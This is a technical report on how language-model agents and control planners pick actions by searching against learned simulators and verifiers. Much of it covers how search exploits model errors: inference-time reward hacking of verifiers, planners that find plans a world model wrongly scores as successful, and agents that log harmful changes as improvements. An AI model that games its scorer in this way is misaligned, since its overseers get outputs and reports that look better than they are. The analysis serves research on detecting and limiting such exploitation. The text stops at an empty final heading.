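# Search against learned simulators and verifiers in language-model agents

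## What is search against a learned simulator or verifier?

Search against a learned simulator or verifier is a way of choosing actions. A program generates several candidate actions or plans, a trained model predicts what each would lead to, and a second model (or the same one) scores each prediction. The program then takes the candidate with the highest score. The method comes from robotics and game playing. From about 2023, researchers applied it to language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to read an instruction and carry it out by clicking, typing or calling software tools. The method's characteristic weakness is that a candidate can rank first either because it is good or because the models overestimate it, and the ranking doesn't show which.

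### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest 512 GB disk in an online shop. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar disk-buying task to illustrate WebDreamer, an agent that plans using simulated web pages.

The agent starts on the shop's homepage. It receives an observation, which is a screenshot or the page's text. The state also includes the stock database, hidden parts of the page and variables on the shop's server, most of which the agent cannot see. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a language model prompted with the instruction and the current page. Before acting, the agent collects three suggestions from the policy: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", and type "Disk" into the search box.

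A simulator is a learned model that predicts what the environment will show after an action. WebDreamer's simulator is a prompted language model that writes a short description of what would change. For the click on "Electronics", it predicts a page with three sub-categories, including "Computers & Accessories". The model then simulates a click on that sub-category and predicts the next page. The planning horizon is the number of steps simulated before a real action, which is two in this example.

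A scorer then gives each imagined path a number. Gu and colleagues prompt a language model to mark a path as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and average several marks. Three marks of "on track" and one of "complete" would give 0.625. In their example, "Electronics" scores highest, so the agent clicks it, waits for the real page to load, and starts again from that page.

Engineers know this loop as model-predictive control: plan some steps ahead, execute the first, observe, plan again. With o for the observation and a for a candidate action, the choice at each step is

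a* = the a that maximises score(sim(o, a)).

The agent discards the imagined second click and plans a new one from the real page. Replanning limits how long a wrong prediction can affect the agent's choices, but it cannot undo a click already made.

Much of the literature uses "world model" for what this report calls a simulator, and *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) treats the two terms as interchangeable. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based simulators, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a simulator as a function from a state and a candidate action to a text description of the next state. They also say a world model acts "as verifier" when its predictions are used to screen actions the policy has already proposed, which combines a simulator with a scorer.

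### Ways of comparing candidates

The disk agent compares single clicks by looking a little way past each, while other agents compare whole attempts. In best-of-n, the agent draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a verifier, which judges whether a step or a finished attempt is correct. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates verifiers trained on the correctness of the final answer from those trained on the correctness of each step. Step-level training matters when a search has to judge unfinished attempts, as in beam search. Beam search extends several partial attempts in parallel and keeps only the top-scored ones at each step, so a beam of width three would carry three partial routes through the shop.

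Tree search can also return to a branch it had left. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that works on real web pages. A value function estimates how likely the task is to succeed from a given state. At each step, the search takes the most promising state from a queue of unexamined ones, scores it, gets up to five next actions from the language model, and adds the resulting pages to the queue. It stops when a state's value passes a threshold or when it has examined 20 states, and then goes to the best state it found.

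Model-predictive control can be combined with any of these methods, because it determines only when the agent commits to a real action. For example, an agent can run a tree search inside a simulator, execute one click, and then plan again. Each method has a setting for the amount of search, such as n, the beam width or the number of states examined, which the user can raise without changing the models.

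### Why simulate before acting

Agents need a simulator mainly because actions on a real website are hard to undo. A browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed, so the agent of Koh and colleagues resets the whole site and replays its actions from the start whenever it switches to a different branch of the search. This works on benchmark websites that researchers host themselves, but a customer cannot reset a live shop. The procedure is also slow. On a classifieds site, Gu and colleagues measured 749 seconds per task for tree search on real pages, compared with 184 for planning on simulated pages and 68 for an agent that did not search.

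Some actions cannot be undone. An agent that ran best-of-five over finished attempts on the live shop could place five orders before the verifier compared the attempts. *WebOperator* (2025) presents a tree-search agent for the web that, after such an action, treats the earlier states as invalid and makes the current page the new root of the tree. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) argues that an edit or a deletion in office software may be just as permanent, and that a simulator lets the agent compare outcomes without touching the user's live data. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that when an agent calls software tools, each call changes a hidden state that the agent cannot observe directly, so it may not know what it would have to undo.

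There is a strong case for simulation when actions are expensive or can't be undone. But the scorer then evaluates a prediction that nobody has checked.

### Four arrangements

The errors that can affect a decision depend on the sources of the outcomes and the scores. Outcomes come from either the real environment or a simulator. Scores come from either a learned scorer or the true reward, which is the task's own test of success, such as a rule that returns 1 if the agent has ordered the right disk and 0 otherwise. All four combinations occur. In work on web agents, the rarest is a learned simulator with a true reward. An example from control is *pico-WAM* (2026), in which a planner uses learned dynamics to choose action sequences and a known geometric objective to rank the results.

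| Outcomes | Scores | Example | Errors that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | True reward | Koh and colleagues, in a comparison run with the benchmark's own success test | Missed candidates |
| Real environment | Learned scorer | Koh and colleagues, in their main system | Missed candidates; wrong scores for real pages |
| Learned simulator | True reward | *pico-WAM* | Missed candidates; wrong predictions |
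| Learned simulator | Learned scorer | Gu and colleagues | Missed candidates; wrong predictions; wrong scores for predicted pages |

Even a true reward can mislead when it is applied to simulated outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the basket will hold a 512 GB disk for $19, the success rule returns 1 because the predicted basket meets its conditions.

When the simulator and the scorer are both learned, their errors can also compound. A scorer that works on real outcomes may fail on predicted ones. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The same score separated successes from failures when computed on real outcomes, but did no better than chance on the model's predictions of those outcomes. Gu and colleagues try to guard against this by stating in their scorer's prompt that the predicted changes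 may be unfaithful and that an unreasonable prediction probably means failure. This warning can help against absurd pages, but it may not catch a plausible prediction such as the $19 disk.

### Model error, search error and exploitation

Three different faults can send the agent home with the wrong disk. Write P(a) for the value that the models predict for candidate a, T(a) for its true value, and e(a) for the error, so that

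P(a) = T(a) + e(a).

Ordinary model error means only that e(a) is not zero, and it is often harmless. If the simulator predicts every price $5 too low, the cheapest disk is still the cheapest. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error shared by all candidates leaves their ranking unchanged. An error that differs between candidates can do damage, even if it doesn't overestimate any candidate's value. For example, the simulator may wrongly predict that the best disk is out of stock, so the agent buys the next cheapest, whose value the models predicted correctly.

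Search error means that the search misses a good candidate. For example, the agent never considers sorting the results by price, so it never reaches the listing that its own models would have ranked first. Trying more candidates, or choosing them better, would help here, but improving the models would not.

Model exploitation is optimisation that raises predicted value without a matching gain in true value, by finding candidates with a large positive e(a). Suppose one of forty listings is marked "from $19", where $19 buys the 128 GB version, and the simulator mistakes this for the price of 512 GB. An agent that compares three listings will probably miss this one, but an agent that compares all forty will rank it first because of the misreading. The gap P(a) − T(a) for the chosen candidate is its overestimation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the planner as an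 adversary of its own model that actively seeks out optimistic errors. The planner need not seek them deliberately, though, because taking the maximum over many candidates is enough to select them.

A claim of exploitation is about the effect of additional search, so one overrated plan does not establish it. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) uses "adversarial" only for plans that succeed in the model's prediction and fail when the agent carries them out. The label is useful for describing an outcome, but ordinary model error can produce that outcome even in a search over two candidates.

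Authors also differ in which failures they attribute to search and which to the model. Jia and colleagues score a known working solution with the planner's own models. If it scores higher than every candidate the search tried, they count the failure as a search failure, and otherwise as a scoring failure. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, count a failure as search error if another planner with the same model, scores and budget would have avoided it. When a planner searches a region where the model overrates plans, the resulting failure can be a scoring failure under the first definition and a search error under the second. The shares of failure that the two groups attribute to search are therefore not comparable.

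### A test for exploitation

One way to find the cause of a failure is to replace the simulator with the real environment and run the same planner again. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) defines how much to attribute to model error by comparing the true returns of the two runs. *IMWM* (2026) reports that its planner barely improved after such a swap, and attributes the remaining failures to too small a search budget. The learned score stayed in place, however, so the swap alone rules out only the predictor. This test measures the total effect of the simulator's errors on performance, but it can't separate exploitation from ordinary model error, since a perfect simulator removes both.

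An experiment that varies the search while holding the models fixed can show whether the search is missing good candidates or finding errors in the models. The experimenter keeps the tasks, starting states and source of candidates the same, and raises n, the budget or the number of optimisation steps. At each setting, they record the predicted value of the chosen candidate, then execute it and record its true value. By the equation above, any rise in predicted value is a rise in true value, a rise in error, or both. If predicted and true value rise together, the smaller search was missing good candidates. If predicted value rises while true value stalls or falls, the extra search is finding errors. If neither changes, the search has nothing new left to find, and the remaining failures come from ordinary model error or from a source that never proposes a good candidate.

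Liu and colleagues ran this test on a planner for AntMaze, a simulated maze-walking task, with the simulator frozen. They measured error as the distance between where a plan ended and where it should have ended. The predicted error fell throughout the run, while the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 optimisation steps and then changed little. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, so most of the later steps improved the plan's score without improving the plan. Over the whole run, the gap between predicted and true error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

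The test has three requirements that are easy to overlook. First, researchers need the true value of each chosen candidate, so they must be able to reset the environment to the same state, which again means using a benchmark rather than a live shop. Second, the source of candidates must stay the same as n increases. If the language model's proposals also become more random, either change could cause a drop in true value. Third, there must be room for improvement. Once the agent has found the cheapest disk, the true value cannot rise. If the score then rises from 0.9 to 1.0 with further search, that is not a sign of exploitation, because the chosen disk is still the right one.

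## Why does choosing the highest score favour errors?

The agent that misread "from $19" relied on a simulator with a systematic fault. Search can lead to overestimates even when the models have no such fault. Suppose the error e(a) averages zero for every candidate, so that each score is right on average. The highest of several such scores is still too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and warned decision analysts to expect disappointment from the option they pick.

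Let c be the chosen candidate and b the truly best one. Since c has the highest score, P(c) is at least P(b). P(b) averages T(b), because b's error averages zero, and T(b) is at least T(c), because b is the best. So on average P(c) is at least T(c), and the two are equal on average only if the errors never change which candidate is chosen.

If three candidates are equally good and their errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is on average 0.85 too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the case of errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the overestimation is

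ε(n − 1)/(n + 1),

which is zero for one action, a third of ε for two and two thirds for five. They were studying Q-learning, a method that trains a value function on its own highest estimates, so each overestimate enters the next round of training. For a route of 60 steps with five actions at each, they calculated that learning should fail unless ε stays below 0.00943, where reaching the goal is worth 1. A search that ranks its candidates once has no such feedback, although it may use a value function that somebody trained this way.

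The overestimation is largest when the candidates are equally good, and it disappears when one is better than the rest by more than the errors can offset. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves lead to nearly equal positions, than in games with few good moves. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Choosing among forty similar disks in a shop is closer to the navigation case.

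### When more search still helps

Overestimation can grow without making the choice worse. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an error, which are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. The highest of n draws from a standard Gaussian averages κₙ, which is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100, so the highest score averages √2 · κₙ. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the highest score is true value and half is error, and both halves grow with n.

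| Candidates | Score of the chosen one | Its true value | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Overestimation, the gap between predicted and true value, grows steadily and more than doubles between 4 and 100 candidates. The true value also more than doubles, so an experimenter who tracked only the gap might wrongly conclude that the agent should search less.

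*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general form. If the true values have variance s² and the errors have variance e², the real share of a high score is h² = s²/(s² + e²). With σ² = s² + e², the chosen candidate has an average true value of h²σκₙ, and its score exceeds that value by an average of (1 − h²)σκₙ. A poor scorer makes h² small, which slows the gain but does not reverse it. With an error variance of 9, the best-scoring of 16 candidates has an average score of 5.58 and an average true value of 0.56, which is still better than a single draw.

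Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. When all the scores are equally reliable, this multiplies them by the same h² and keeps their order, so the agent gets a less biased estimate but buys the same disk. Shrinkage changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others.

Hu and Tang also checked the formula in running systems where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small set of questions. The errors came from chance in a small test, not from a learned scorer, so the researchers could easily measure them by scoring every rewrite on 600 more questions. With 16 questions in the small set, the winning rewrite kept between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage over the other candidates. The Gaussian formula predicted that share with an average error of 0.064, but it was too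 optimistic where a few rewrites had extreme effects.

### When true value falls

Suppose an agent draws n finished attempts at the purchase. Each is correct with probability 0.30. With probability 0.69 it is wrong and the verifier scores it below the correct ones. With probability 0.01 it is wrong and gets the top score, perhaps because the agent bought the 128 GB disk from the "from $19" listing and the verifier misread the order page.

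Best-of-n succeeds if the draw contains no top-scored wrong attempt and at least one correct one. The chance of no top-scored wrong attempt is 0.99ⁿ. From this one subtracts the chance that every attempt is an ordinary wrong one, 0.69ⁿ, which gives

success = 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

The table compares this with the chance that the draw contains at least one correct attempt, and with a simpler rule in which the verifier only accepts or rejects each attempt. The verifier accepts the correct attempts and the 1%, and the agent picks one of these at random.

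| Attempts | At least one is correct | Highest score | Random accepted attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 16 | >0.99 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 64 | >0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 256 | >0.99 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

When the agent submits the attempt with the highest score, its success rate peaks at n = 10. An experiment that stopped at n = 8 would have shown only improvement. At n = 256, the agent has about 77 correct attempts to choose from on average, but it usually submits an incorrect attempt.

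Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general result behind the third column. As n grows, success tends towards the share of correct candidates in the highest score band, which here is zero. If that share is below the success rate already reached at a smaller n, success must eventually fall. For the accept-or-reject rule, Iyengar proves that success never falls with n and levels off at the share of accepted attempts that are correct, here 0.30/0.31. The same 1% of errors lowers success by three points under the accept-or-reject rule but eliminates nearly all of it under highest-score selection. Highest-score selection depends on where the errors sit in the ranking, which the verifier's overall accuracy does not reveal.

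Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the "hacking threshold" and present a theorem that true reward under best-of-n either moves in only one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. If one attempt in 10,000 in the example above were correct and scored above all the others, replacing an ordinary correct one, success would be 0.88 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 256 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so it would reverse direction twice. There is a single reversal if average true value rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it. That pattern may be common, but an experimenter has to check for it.

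### Which errors cause the fall

If every candidate's error comes from the same distribution, independently of its true value, picking the highest score is at least as good on average as picking a candidate at random. This is because, with everything else fixed, a higher true value never makes a candidate less likely to win. Independent errors can still erase the gain from search. In the worked example, success drops from 0.30 to 0.08, which is possible only because the largest errors belong to wrong attempts.

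When errors are independent of true value, the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one is enormous and the other is ordinary. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this to scores that are the sum of true value and error. They select candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold, much as a larger n raises the winning score. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, the average true value of the selected candidates returns to the average for all candidates. If the errors have very light tails, as Gaussian errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value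 of the selected candidates grows without bound.

A verifier that scores between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors in this strict sense. It can still make rare errors much larger than the usual differences in quality, and then it is more practical to measure how reliable the top score band is.

Errors can also favour bad candidates without any bias in the scores. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard Gaussian and the scorer is exact for every candidate worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the middling ones it adds a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 4. Nothing is overestimated on average, yet very high scores come almost entirely from the middling group, because luck produces them far more often than merit does. The true value of the selection therefore stays bounded however high the threshold. (They put its limit at 0. The calculation gives 1,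 the top of the middling group, since better candidates in that group need less luck.)

Hu and Tang describe a related case in which the agent can also choose to change nothing. If all the proposed changes are equally harmful, their scores differ only by luck. The more proposals there are, the more likely it is that at least one appears to beat the present state. The agent therefore accepts harmful changes more often and logs each one as an improvement.

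It is unclear which kind of error language-model scorers have. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian. Earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had nevertheless found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent, because outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They measured the distribution of scores, not of errors, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about errors that occur once in a million outputs.

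### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on useful search from Gaussian errors alone. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is right and that the other n − 1 are equally wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and every score has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The right candidate's expected score has no upward bias, because it is a single draw. The best of the wrong ones benefits from a maximum over n − 1 errors, which for large n is roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this bonus equal to Δ and solving for n gives

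n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

For Δ/σ = 2.33, n̂ is about 16. The paper's version of beam search compares k² candidates at each step for a beam of width k, so 16 candidates correspond to a width of 4. Because Δ/σ is squared inside an exponential, a modest improvement in the scorer raises the limit a great deal.

The derivation doesn't establish Dalal and colleagues' conclusion that search beyond n̂ should degrade performance. At n̂ the right candidate and the best wrong one have the same expected score, but the right one can still have a good chance of winning. When their model is integrated numerically with Δ/σ = 2.33 and n = 16, the right candidate wins about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick from the same pool. With 100 candidates, the figures are about 44% and 1%. The floor for independent errors applies here too, so choosing by score beats choosing at random for every n.

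The drop from 70% to 44% comes from assuming that extra candidates are always wrong. If each draw instead has a fixed chance of being right, more draws also bring more right candidates. With equal Gaussian errors, candidates with higher scores are more likely to be right, and by Iyengar's result the success rate then rises towards 1 as the number of draws grows.

Their theorem is weaker than their conclusion. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a wrong choice, and at n̂ that bound reaches 1, which is uninformative. They also remark that the resulting beam width is a lower limit on the safe width. The formula can therefore indicate when the theorem no longer guarantees anything. An actual loss from wider search, which their beam-search experiments found with one scorer, points to errors of a different kind from those in their model.

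### How far best-of-n moves from the policy

A search can exploit only the errors that affect its candidates' scores, and best-of-n samples all its candidates from the policy. Researchers usually measure how far selection shifts the distribution of outputs from the policy's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under best-of-n and its probability under the policy, taken over the outputs that best-of-n selects.

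To calculate it, replace each score by u, the fraction of the policy's outputs that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. So the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound because it assumes that no two draws coincide. If the policy has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. An agent choosing among three possible clicks is close to that case, since the hundredth proposal almost certainly repeats an earlier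 one. Long finished attempts rarely repeat, so the formula is nearly exact for them.

The density nuⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely. In the worked example, the agent submits a top-scored wrong attempt 15% of the time at n = 16, just under 16 times the 1% rate for a single attempt. An error that the policy triggers once in a million attempts would hardly matter at n = 16.

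A scorer can be unsafe to optimise even when the divergence is small. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. It does so by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score.

### How simulator errors build up over steps

With a learned simulator, errors also depend on the planning horizon, because each predicted page becomes the input for the next prediction. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the value of the same plan in the simulator and in the real environment. Let H be the horizon and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in a predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest total difference between predicted and true probabilities of the next state, so that moving 5% of the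 probability from the right page to a wrong one gives ε_T = 0.10. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive for a fixed number of steps,

|P − T| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4.

The first term adds up H reward errors. In the second, each step sends at most ε_T/2 of the probability to a wrong state, which can change the value of all the remaining steps. The number of remaining steps falls from H − 1 to 0, and these counts add up to H(H − 1)/2. Early errors therefore add the most to the bound. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) removes this extra weight on early errors from its own bound by training separate models to predict one, two or more steps ahead directly.

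With ε_T = 0.10 and perfect reward predictions, the bound is 0.05 for two steps and 2.25 for ten. For fifty steps it is 61, which is useless because the total reward cannot exceed 50. Lobel and Parr tighten the bound by noting that probability already misplaced cannot be misplaced again. At least 0.95ᵗ of the probability is still correctly placed after t steps, which gives a bound of 31.5 for fifty steps. If only the final page counts, as in the disk purchase, the same reasoning limits the error in predicted success to 1 − 0.95ᴴ, which is 0.10 for two clicks and 0.40 for ten.

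In continuous control, errors can grow much faster. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, considers dynamics in which one step can multiply the distance between two states by a factor L. If L is above 1, a one-step error of ε can grow roughly in proportion to Lᴴ over H steps. If L is below 1, later steps shrink earlier errors and the total error stays bounded.

The lemma concerns a plan fixed in advance, but a planner chooses its plan using the simulator. Lobel and Parr extend the result to that case. With b as the truly best plan and c as the chosen one,

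T(b) − T(c) ≤ [T(b) − P(b)] + [P(c) − T(c)],

because P(c) is at least P(b). The loss is at most the underestimation of the best plan plus the overestimation of the chosen one, and hence at most twice the lemma's bound. The horizon and the number of candidates can also reinforce each other. In the Gaussian example with 16 candidates, suppose a longer horizon doubles the typical error. Overestimation then rises from 1.25 to 3.16, and true value falls from 1.25 to 0.79.

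All these bounds require the simulator to be accurate in every state that a plan might reach, but training only makes it accurate on average over the states in the training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts the outcome of a treatment from its strength. The model's average error on past data can be arbitrarily small, yet the strength it ranks highest is at the edge of the range, where the model predicts a large benefit and the real benefit is zero. Best-of-n would pick that treatment only if the policy proposed it, whereas a planner that optimises over the whole range would find it.

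## What do planners in control tasks do to a learned model?

Experiments in model-based reinforcement learning show that planners find regions where a model wrongly predicts success. In this setting, an agent learns a simulator from recorded experience and uses it to train a policy or to plan.

### A game won only in the simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a simulator on them, and searched for the policy that survived longest inside the simulator. The policy had only 1,088 parameters and never played the real game during the search.

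Some early policies survived by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The policies could read the simulator's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They think this made the tricks easier to find.

The paper's largest gap between simulated and real scores came from ordinary model error rather than exploitation. The simulator has a temperature setting that controls how random its predictions are. At the lowest setting, the trained policy survived 2,086 steps in the simulator and 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 of a random policy. The simulated monsters never shot at that setting, whatever the agent did, so any policy would have scored well. The vanishing fireballs, by contrast, are a case of exploitation,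 because only particular movements produced them. At a temperature of 1.15, where the simulated game was harder than the real one, the policy survived 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game.

### Planning as an attack on the simulator

A policy search of this kind ends before the agent acts, whereas a planner searches again at every decision. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo et al., 2019) describes planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model, like altering an image until a classifier mislabels it. In the paper's main example, a planner sets three valves of a chemical reactor over 300 time steps, so a plan contains 900 numbers. The planner used a simulator trained on about half a million steps of ordinary operation. It ran 10,000 rounds of gradient descent, adjusting every number in the plan to improve the predicted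 result. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly. The simulator predicted success, but when the plan was applied to the reactor benchmark, the pressure exceeded its limit.

On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole with a single control, the planners didn't exploit the simulator. On Half-cheetah, where the agent makes a two-legged robot run by driving six joints, planning with gradient descent kept the predicted return high while the true return fell. Boney and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of controls. But the Cartpole simulator was also very accurate after a few episodes, which could also explain the difference.

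Their remedy is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore recorded trajectories after the researchers add noise to them. It restores unfamiliar trajectories badly, so the planner subtracts the restoration error from a plan's score. With this penalty, gradient planning on Half-cheetah went from failing completely to an average return of 12,796. The penalty also raised a sampling planner's return from 10,955 to 12,967, although returns varied by about 3,000 either way. But it discourages exploration too, and agents that trained with it learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes.

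### Thirty rounds of planning

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* gives the clearest recent measurement. Its main test uses a simulator from *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) that predicts the features of the next camera image, which are the numbers a pretrained vision network computes from it. In the *DINO-WM* Wall task, the agent must pass through a door to reach a target position in another room, shown in a goal image. A plan's score is the squared distance between the features predicted for its last image and those of the goal image. A smaller distance is better, so overestimating a plan here means predicting too small a distance.

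The planner is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. A plan has 25 movements, and the search runs as follows.

1. Draw 300 plans from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences.
2. Run each plan through the simulator and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest plans and refit the mean and spread of the Gaussian to them.
4. Draw 300 new plans from the refitted Gaussian, and continue until 30 rounds are complete.
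5. Return the mean of the last Gaussian as the plan.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) moves its sampling distribution towards the highest-scoring plans after each round, whereas best-of-n always draws from the same policy. After 30 rounds, CEM can reach plans that its first Gaussian would almost never have produced.

The plan from every round was executed on 148 Wall problems, always from the same starting state. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30. In a longer run, it fell to 0.28 after 60. The median predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose after round 11, a pattern that indicates exploitation. Drawing 900 plans per round instead of 300 did not have this effect, and success after 30 rounds was 0.45. The drop in success therefore seems to come more from repeated refitting than from the number of plans compared.

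A second measurement supports this reading. The researchers executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost, but at round 20 only 44% did. This share corresponds to h² in the Gaussian example, except that it shrinks as the search continues.

The researchers then tested thirteen combinations of simulator, task and planner, using three released simulators and two planners, CEM and MPPI. MPPI averages its sampled plans, giving more weight to the better-scoring ones. For each combination, they took the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved and measured the share that the final plan failed. This share was between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. With CEM and the DINO-WM simulators, it was 52% on Wall but zero on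 PushT, a block-pushing task, and on the maze task PointMaze.

These shares overstate the harm from longer search because they count a problem as solved if any one of the planner's 30 plans solved it. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, CEM lost 16% of its solved problems, but its success rate fell only from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64. Some problems probably switched between success and failure from round to round. The evidence from Wall is stronger because the success rate fell by 17 points.

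### Why the failing plans are hard to spot

An agent might try to detect such plans before carrying them out. The researchers measured how often each of several warning scores ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, where 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training data did no better than chance, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. On Wall, the predicted endings of all but one failing plan were as close to the training data as real images were. The simulator predicted an ordinary arrival at the goal for a plan that would not get there, much as it might predict an ordinary product page for the $19 disk.

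Some failing plans contained movements larger than any in the training data. Clipping every movement to the training range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom, another navigation task. On Cube, only 3% of the movements were out of range before clipping. The search had combined movements within that range into sequences that the simulator mispredicted.

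The method that worked best, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions agree with its predicted states. It uses an inverse-dynamics network, which takes two consecutive states and estimates the action between them. These simulators predict one state for every five movements, and many sets of five lead to the same state, so the network estimates only their sum. Suppose the plan moves the agent ten units to the right in total, but the predicted states look like the result of a five-unit move. The planner then adds a penalty for the mismatch:

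new cost = predicted cost + β · (σ_c/σ_r) · r.

Here r is the average squared mismatch, σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of cost and mismatch among the round's candidates, and β is a weight chosen on separate problems. The check changes the choice whenever the failing plan's extra penalty exceeds its advantage in predicted cost, so it doesn't need to identify a failing plan in isolation.

| Planner on Wall | Success of the final plan | Solved problems lost |
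|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 0.39 | 52% |
| With clipped movements | 0.52 | 37% |
| Stopped at a round chosen on other problems | 0.56 | – |
| With a penalty for disagreement among five simulators | 0.61 | – |
| With the round-trip check | 0.76 | 10% |
| With corrected training data and no check | 0.82 | 5% |

The last row points to the cause. In the images of the released Wall data, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The simulator learned both rates and still had a normal validation error. It predicted only half of the agent's true change in position for each action, and the search exploited this error by choosing movements that were too large. Fine-tuning the simulator on corrected positions raised success to 0.82, while the same fine-tuning on the original positions reached only 0.42 on a set of 50 problems. Most of the failure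 on Wall therefore comes from one fault in the data, so the size of the failure is a poor guide to what happens with sound data.

The check also raised success on Cube from 0.64 to 0.79. It brought no significant gain for the six planners that had lost few problems, and success was sometimes lower with it, falling from 0.67 to 0.52 for one PushT planner. *Agentic World Modeling* warns that the errors of inverse-dynamics models accumulate at the edges of the training data, where an accurate check matters most for planning.

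Replanning can hide the problem. The released settings for Wall stop each search after 10 rounds and let the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. After a second plan, success was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. On Cube, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 even with replanning.

### Better at judging plans than at making them

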